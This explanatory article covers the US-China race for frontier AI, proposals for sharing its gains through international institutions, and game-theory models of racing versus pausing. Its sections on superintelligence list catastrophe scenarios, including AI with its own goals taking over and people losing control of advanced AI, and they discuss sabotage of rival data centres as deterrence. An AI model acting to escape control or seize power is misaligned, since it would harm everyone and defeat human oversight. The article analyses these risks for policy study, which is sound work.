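# Sharing the gains from AI: winner-take-all and positive-sum views, and models for international cooperation

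## Background: the race, the gains and what could be shared

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some people who study the competition expect the leader to take nearly all the gains, which gives every state and company a reason to try to win. Others think the gains are large enough for everybody to profit, and that states should build or govern the technology together. Proposals for doing so usually borrow from older institutions, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly.

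### The competitors

The race is for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. One of these, DeepSeek, was almost unknown until early 2025, when its sudden rise wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because the trained parameters are published. Users have downloaded China's open models more than 10 billion times, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

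The US and Chinese governments each back their own side. Washington's main tool is control over compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that companies need to train and run AI. US-led restrictions keep some of the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

The size of the American lead depends on how it is measured. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Both could be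 right, since a few points on a test can represent many months of work when the whole field is moving fast. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Chan and Castillo that the gap was "narrow and fragile". But outsiders can compare only the models they can test, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

Frontier models now work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for making models act as their makers intend remain imperfect. Much of the argument about who will gain concerns two further stages. Artificial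 general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Sums, prizes and shares

A poker game among friends is zero-sum because whatever one player wins, the others lose. Trade between neighbours is positive-sum. If one has spare tomatoes and the other has spare eggs, a swap leaves both better off, so the total value to them grows. A job opening is winner-take-all. Ten people may prepare and apply, but one gets the salary and the others, even the runner-up, get nothing.

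A winner-take-all race isn't necessarily zero-sum, though people often treat the two as the same idea. "Zero-sum" means the total is fixed, while "winner-take-all" describes how the total is divided. For example, a race to patent a drug can give the world a new medicine and still send all the royalties to one firm.

The same event can also be positive-sum in wealth and zero-sum in power. Suppose two states each have an economy of size 100, and AI lifts the first to 400 and the second to 200. Their combined wealth has tripled from 200 to 600, but the first state's share of it has risen from half to two-thirds, while the second's has fallen from half to one-third. Because shares always add up to one, the first state's gain of about 17 percentage points is matched by an equal loss for the second. If military and diplomatic weight follows a state's share, the second government has lost ground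 even though its citizens' income has doubled. Scholars of international relations call this the problem of relative gains, meaning what one side gains compared with its rival.

How much relative gains should count depends on how large a lead can become. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. If AI can produce one, a promise to share the wealth afterwards would mean little to the loser, who could not enforce it. Otherwise, the state with 200 in the example has good reason to be pleased.

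### Four things states could share

When politicians call for the world to share AI, they may mean safety, access, income or control. A deal on one of these would not necessarily lead to the others.

Safety here means protection from the harm AI can do, whoever built it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point to models that help design dangerous chemicals or cyberweapons, and to accidents in high-stakes uses. Such harm crosses borders, so a state that regulates only its own companies may fail to protect its own people. Safety is also easy to share in one respect, because a rival can adopt a technique that makes models more reliable without leaving less of it for anyone else. Ho and colleagues add that this can leave safety research underfunded, since each party hopes somebody else will pay. But researchers who study a model closely may learn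 enough to copy it, which gives its owner a commercial reason to keep them out and the owner's government a strategic one.

Access is the ability to use AI, which requires infrastructure and skills as well as an account. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that one-third of humanity was still offline and that a few countries and companies held most of the computing power, expertise and investment. Ordinary commerce spreads a good deal of access through subscriptions and free downloads, without any treaty. But wider access carries risks because AI is dual-use, so a general-purpose model that helps a hospital can also help an attacker.

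A country can have excellent access to AI but earn very little income from it. Its firms may become more productive by paying a foreign company for each use, but that company earns its profits, and pays much of the tax on them, abroad. To share in that income, people need a claim on it, such as a tax, a stake in the company or a transfer between governments.

Control is a say over which systems companies build, when, and within what limits. It is the hardest of the four to share because each new vote dilutes the existing ones, whereas adding a user to a model takes little away from its owner.

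Open-weight models provide some of these goods without the others. A ministry that downloads one gains access that no foreign supplier can switch off, and it can adapt the model as it likes, but it gets no share of the developer's revenue and no say over the next model. Deliberate transfers are usually called benefit sharing, which covers providing access, income, skills or infrastructure, but not control, to people or states that would not otherwise receive them.

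### The race and the common good in official words

Race framing is the habit of describing AI development as a contest between states or companies that one side must win. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, is its fullest official expression, and "Winning the Race" stands above the title on the cover. Three senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction. The United States, they wrote, "is in a race to achieve global dominance", and they likened the contest to the space race. Their reason was that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" would set the standards for the rest of the world and draw wide benefits from its position, both economic and military. (In *AI Action Plan*, the short summary on the government's website, the benefits are "economic and security".)

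This claim is about size and adoption, and it differs from the claim that whoever reaches superintelligence first takes everything. In the officials' account, the winner is the country whose chips, models and standards most of the world uses, so the plan includes other countries as customers. Washington would export the whole range of American AI, from hardware to applications, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", since buyers it turned away would go to its rivals. It would also tighten controls on chips bound for adversaries, explore ways to check the location of advanced chips, and use tariffs against allies that sell adversaries what the US withholds. The result is positive-sum inside the alliance and close to zero-sum towards China. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* is more critical of the alliance, finding that the plan presents partners mostly as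 potential customers or obstacles.

When the plan came out, The Hill reported that observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. President Trump put the point more starkly in September 2026, when he said at his golf resort in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Critics reply that such talk can itself intensify the race.

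China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published in the same month as the American plan, by contrast calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". In economics, a public good is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use doesn't diminish for others, such as street lighting. Frontier AI mostly fails the first test, because companies can refuse customers and governments can withhold chips, so the phrase is better read as a view of what AI ought to be. Just Security observes that the Chinese plan avoids mentioning the United States or any other country. Still, the plan asks states to "reduce and remove technology barriers", which would benefit China because it is under export controls.

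President Xi Jinping took the same line a year later. AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's solo, he told the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where he also announced a new World AI Cooperation Organization. The text of Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, contains specific offers to developing countries:

- 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years
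- centres for applying AI, set up with groupings such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
- an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries

These offers give other countries access and skills, but no share of Chinese companies' revenue and no vote on what those companies build. China is also still competing. Xinhua's report on the speech described the country as "a global leader in AI development", with core AI industries worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025.

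Guterres asked for more than either government has offered. He demanded a say in control for every country, telling the same audience that "every nation needs a seat at the table", and promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which could pay for access. But the UN builds no frontier models and makes no chips, so it has little to bargain with except its legitimacy.

### What international institutions could do

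If states wanted to share some of the gains from AI, they would need international bodies to do so. A paper by Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, remains a useful survey of the options. It lists eight functions that such bodies could perform. Four concern technology: conducting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute. The paper groups these functions into four model institutions.

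| Model institution | Its work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Thin research base; political pressure on experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, possibly check compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization | Slow procedures; persuading states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
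| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop AI and give wide access to it | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spread of dual-use technology; lack of infrastructure and skills |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct joint research on making AI safe | CERN; ITER, the international fusion project | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from the companies |

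Scientific consensus is harder to reach on AI than on climate. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was far less extensive in 2023, and the subject changes faster than the climate does. A UN scientific panel on AI now exists, and Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that its 40 experts finished a report in three months. That is quick enough to be useful, but it leaves little time for the line-by-line government approval that gives IPCC summaries their authority.

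Rules raise the problem of verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Ho and colleagues describe several methods. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stronger method is to monitor whether governments adopt and enforce good rules, as aviation's regulator does. The most intrusive would be to detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the model of nuclear safeguards, which use accounting and inspections to show that material has not gone to weapons. Reliance on large amounts of compute makes detection easier, because big training runs are easier to find than small ones. But a state may fear that its rival will cheat in secret or that inspectors will pass on its own secrets. Negotiators have often failed to settle such fears, as when they tried and failed to agree on verification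 for the Biological Weapons Convention.

One way to persuade states to accept inspectors is to reward countries that follow the rules with AI or compute from the Collaborative. Another is to exclude countries that don't. States already close their airspace to flights from places that lack the aviation body's certification, and they could refuse AI imports on similar grounds. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a neutral coalition with strong AI of its own could calm a race by making it less dangerous to fall behind. They answer "yes" to whether monitoring compliance and controlling inputs would help to manage geopolitical risk, but only "maybe" for developing frontier AI together and distributing access.

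They are equally cautious about treating access as a form of aid. Poor societies face much deeper obstacles than the lack of a model, and a Collaborative would also have to fund education, infrastructure and local businesses. It might be a worse use of the money than ordinary development programmes.

The scheme barely addresses income. The Collaborative could set fair prices for access, and members of the Safety Project could jointly own commercially valuable discoveries or license them cheaply, but none of the eight functions transfers AI profits from the countries that earn them to those that don't.

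## Does the first to build superintelligence take everything?

The belief that the first to build superintelligence takes everything is a chain of four claims:

1. AI that is good at AI research speeds up the making of better AI.
2. The leader gains most from this, so its lead over its rivals grows.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The advantage lasts, because its holder can stop anyone from catching up.

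Each claim depends on those above it. If each had a 70 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance that all four were true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. But a government that saw a one-in-four chance of falling permanently under a rival's power would still treat it as an emergency.

The standard version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a decisive strategic advantage as one that allows "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a finishing line and that only this kind of advantage provides one. Competition over gross domestic product has no finishing line, because a country that falls behind can catch up later.

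### The case for racing

The best-known argument that America should race to build superintelligence is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He feared that if China built it first, the result could be totalitarian rule that nobody could ever overthrow.

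Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make the technology safer. A country a year ahead of its rival can stop for six months to test its systems and still be ahead. He wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead this way if necessary, and to use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

Supporters of racing think it matters a great deal which state wins. A decisive advantage would remove every outside check on the winner, so the rest of the world would have to rely on the winner's own institutions to restrain it. They expect a democracy to leave other countries more freedom than an authoritarian state would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related case in October 2024, calling for a coalition of democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI. A month later, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme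 like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

The argument still has powerful supporters. President Trump has put it as "whoever wins AI wins". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

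Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, add two arguments for it. First, AGI that does what people want could cure diseases and make everybody richer, so people would go without those benefits for each year it is delayed. Second, research on alignment, or how to make AI act as its makers intend, may depend on having the most capable models. Researchers need to study these models and may soon need them to help with the research. If so, slowing AI down would also slow the work of making it safe.

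### Is AI speeding up AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to do it. METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from task length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

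These are mostly software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to research next also takes judgement, so a model with a 27-hour horizon may still need people to direct it.

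METR also used Anthropic's internal data to look directly for AI's effect on research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

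In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause then was reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason by rewarding correct answers. Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

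OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

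The sharp bend in the curve may mostly reflect a backlog of human work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the test text was a small sample and that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Broader indices of capability don't show the same bend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's attempt to explain the difference.

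AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so it is very likely speeding up their research at least somewhat. The size of the speedup is much less certain, and the rest of the chain depends on it.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one six months behind the other, and capability doubles every six months. The leader is then always twice as capable. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader would be about 3.2 times as capable. In general, the ratio of their capabilities is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time, so it stays the same however long the race goes on.

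Now suppose that AI speeds up AI research, so that each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before: 6 months, then 4.8, then 3.84 and so on. The number of doublings after *t* months is then ln(1 − *t*/30) ÷ ln(0.8), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 30. Something would slow progress before then, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be hurried, but until that happens the leader's advantage grows quickly.

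| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage if doubling always takes six months | Leader's advantage if each doubling takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 12 | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| 18 | 2 times | 3.5 times |
| 24 | 2 times | 8.6 times |
| 27 | 2 times | 30 times |

In the last row the follower is still only six months behind. If the leader's progress stopped at month 27, the follower would catch up at month 33. So even in the accelerating case the leader has only a short period of great superiority, and the race is winner-take-all only if the leader can use that period to do something the follower can't undo.

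The example fixes the lead at six months, but a leader could pull away by keeping its best models for its own research, or a follower could narrow the gap by copying. The best public evidence is the lag between open-weight models and the leading proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a public proprietary model matched an open-weight model's score and the open-weight model's release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same day.

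Nothing in these figures suggests that the leaders are pulling away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models were gaining. They were about 4.4 months behind on METR's tasks, but their time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At the closed models' doubling rate, that lag means their time horizons were about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but its estimate is close to the four months that the research group Epoch AI reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch, found a longer lag in hacking, which matters more to a military rival.

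All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, where a leader using AI to speed up its research would have its largest lead. Some of the followers' speed may also come from distillation, which the leaders could make harder by restricting access to their models. But good ideas are difficult to keep secret, and engineers who change jobs can take algorithms with them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Engineers can't take data centres with them, though, and Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research. The United States has a clearer advantage in compute.

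### From a lead to domination

A thirtyfold lead in software doesn't give a country an equally large lead in military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for superintelligence to provide a decisive military advantage. It must increase military power very quickly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, but it won't start one, since China could destroy an American city in return.

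Superintelligence might do so by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. A design for a perfect missile shield would also be of little use until factories had produced the interceptors, which could easily take longer than the six months in the example. A cyberattack needs no factories, so it is the more plausible route to a sudden advantage.

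A leader could also pull ahead slowly, but Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely to end in domination. The losing states would notice and have time to steal the technology or attack. The benefits would also spread across borders, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. For example, countries that didn't invent electricity could still use it to run their arms factories.

Even a decisive advantage would last only if its holder used it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union, which had stolen secrets from the Manhattan Project, from building its own. Rendall and colleagues argue that Aschenbrenner's plan would likewise require Washington to use its lead to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or, failing that, to disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.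 They call this "a tall order", but concede that people guessing at what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would make these steps possible, and much of the case for racing rests on that possibility.

### Whether racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* uses the assumptions of those who want to race to argue against racing. Katzke and Futerman start from two premises: superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to whoever builds it first, and states understand this and care above all about their survival. A state would therefore see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. If the state can steal the results, the rival loses its advantage. Otherwise, the state has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

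Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader could escape this danger and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the leader has no need to race against it. The leader might work in secret, but the electricity, chips and staff the project needs would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back because it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

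The same premises increase the risk from losing control of AI. A system that can defeat any army is also the most dangerous system to lose control of, and an advantage that appears suddenly implies very fast progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control each new system. Katzke and Futerman also see a threat to democracy, because the people in charge of the system, perhaps a single company or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming power over their own country as over foreign ones.

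A supporter of racing could answer that the trap is weaker than it looks, because states are rarely so clear-sighted. Officials may believe in superintelligence enough to spend money on it but not enough to risk a nuclear war over it. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, have similar doubts. They say that policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either power attacking the other over apparently harmless computing.

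Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a rational state would build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, building is the smaller risk. They reply that an agreement could reduce the 20 percent chance, because each state would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too.

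Aschenbrenner hoped that the checks and balances of the American constitution would protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman respond that a hurried, secret project would escape those checks. This is a serious problem for a policy meant to defend democracy, although an advocate can still argue that democracy has better odds if the United States builds superintelligence first than if China does.

*Against racing to AGI* widens the argument by listing five catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

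- AI with goals of its own takes over.
- A person or group uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival.
- A series of shocks from AI brings down the institutions that hold society together.
- People hand over power to AI little by little, until they can't take it back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that these dangers depend on different assumptions, so dismissing one doesn't rule out the others. If each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23 percent. They add that the gains from winning may be smaller than they appear, because reaching AGI first may not bring domination, and racing also encourages rivals to race.

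Advocates of racing can reply that most of these dangers would exist at any speed, so only the risk that racing adds counts against it. They also think racing reduces some risks. If alignment research needs the most capable models, slower progress at the frontier would leave the world less prepared than the number of extra years suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race diverts people and money from safety. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger depends on how companies use the extra time.

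*Triple Risk* shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent, but it adds more about international politics. Its three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the technology. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. AI also makes military strength harder to judge, because intelligence services can count missiles but cannot measure the value of a model. Two governments that each expect to win are more likely to fight. Rendall and colleagues also question whether the leader would use its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. They find little sign that the Trump administration would, and they doubt that China is racing at all.

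The risk of losing is a weak argument against racing, since a country that stays out while its rival continues will certainly lose. The doubt about how a winner would use its lead is harder to answer. A government with a lead could slow down, but the habits of a race discourage it from doing so. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They see this as a reason to cooperate, because the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. An advocate of racing could see it as a reason for careful developers to build superintelligence first.

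### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, suggests that fear of sabotage could restrain the race. They warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. But a state that saw a rival nearing dominance could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to gain dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

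This is the same threat of attack as in the trap that Katzke and Futerman describe, but put to a more hopeful use. For it to work, a state must notice the dangerous project in time, be able to disable it, and be willing to risk retaliation. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. They think a state might take the risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, and note that the United States took such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis. The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue against relying on this threat in a 2025 article, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

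Noticing the project in time may be the hardest part. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data, but its findings left room for disagreement about how much of the acceleration came from AI. A foreign intelligence service would have worse information when deciding whether to attack, and might have to decide quickly. In the accelerating example above, the leader's advantage grows from 3.5 times to 30 times in nine months.

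Those who favour racing can also reply that sabotage only delays the leader. The leader could spread its computing over more sites, protect it better and use its stronger AI to defend its networks. Each step would make the threat of sabotage less credible, and a rival that expected these steps would have a reason to strike early. To avoid an early strike, or to make an agreement to hold back work, each government would need reliable information about what the other was doing in its largest data centres.

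## How payoffs decide whether rivals cooperate

Even if each government could reliably tell whether its rival was keeping an agreement to hold back, it would still have to decide whether to keep the agreement itself. That decision depends on the payoffs, meaning what each side gets from every combination of choices. Game theory, the mathematics of such decisions, shows that a small change in the payoffs can make both sides prefer to stop a race that neither had dared to leave.

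### Two games that differ in one payoff

In the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau, a group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays in position. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but any of them could leave to chase a rabbit, which would feed that hunter and let the stag escape. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if they both stayed silent than if they both betrayed each other.

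Jervis applied both games to arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The tables below score each outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score first. The scores match those in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on international relations.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
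|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between rivals A and B, A gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. If the reward for racing alone fell below 3, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each side does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint would then be stable because neither side could gain by breaking it. Mutual racing would also be stable because a side that stopped alone would get 1 instead of 2.

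Which of the two happens depends on how much the rivals trust each other. Suppose the scores are amounts and A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 50 percent. If being left behind scored −3 instead of 1, A would need to be more than about 83 percent sure that B would hold back.

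Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the biggest driver of arms races. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to wait. Supporters replied that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The dispute over whether superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage is much the same.

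Cooperation can also survive in a prisoner's dilemma if the two sides play it repeatedly. With the scores above, a side that cheats gains one point now but loses one point in every later round if the victim never cooperates again. On average, cheating then brings no net gain if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. But if cheating once gave a side a decisive advantage, the victim would have no later rounds in which to punish it, so the threat of punishment would do little to deter cheating. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for students of international relations, notes that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

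### A catastrophe that hits both sides

The usual argument for racing to AGI, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe and then dispute, treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this view, each side would rather both slow down than both race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from 2026, shows how the risk of losing control changes the payoffs. If both sides pause, each gets 0. If one side builds superintelligence, it has a probability *d* of escaping control and ruining everybody, in which case each side loses *D*. Otherwise the builder gains *W* and the other side loses *W*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

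Racing alone is therefore worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*, which is better than a mutual pause only if *d* is less than *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if ruin is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if ruin is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The table uses *W* = 10 and *D* = 90.

| What one side gets | 5% chance of ruin | 20% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
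| It races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses while its rival races | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, racing alone is the best outcome, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a mutual pause is best, so the game is a stag hunt. A supporter of racing can't settle the matter by pointing out how terrible it would be to lose, because that doesn't affect the threshold between the two games.

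The chance of ruin affects how much trust a pause requires. In the 20 percent column, a side should pause if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If the chance of ruin were 11 percent, just above the threshold, it would need to be about 90 percent sure. Mutual restraint would still be stable, but modest doubts about the other side's honesty would be enough to end it. One reader of the post objected that superintelligence may be worth far more to an ageing leader than to the country, because getting it soon could make the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely.

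These matrices assume two equal sides. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead and set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. What happens then depends mainly on how bad the two states think a catastrophe would be:

- If they think it bad enough, both pause without needing any assurance.
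- At a somewhat lower cost they are in a stag hunt, which is where Roussel and colleagues place *The Manhattan Trap*.
- If the cost is low and the two are nearly level, both race.
- If the leader fears catastrophe but the laggard fears it less, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

The last case is a serious problem for any plan in which the leader slows down alone. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause becomes easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model shows when a ban would serve a state's interests, but whether governments fear a catastrophe enough to support one is an empirical question.

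### How many corners a race cuts

Developers decide how careful to be as well as whether to race or stop, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the level of care the central choice in its model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. When *μ* is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

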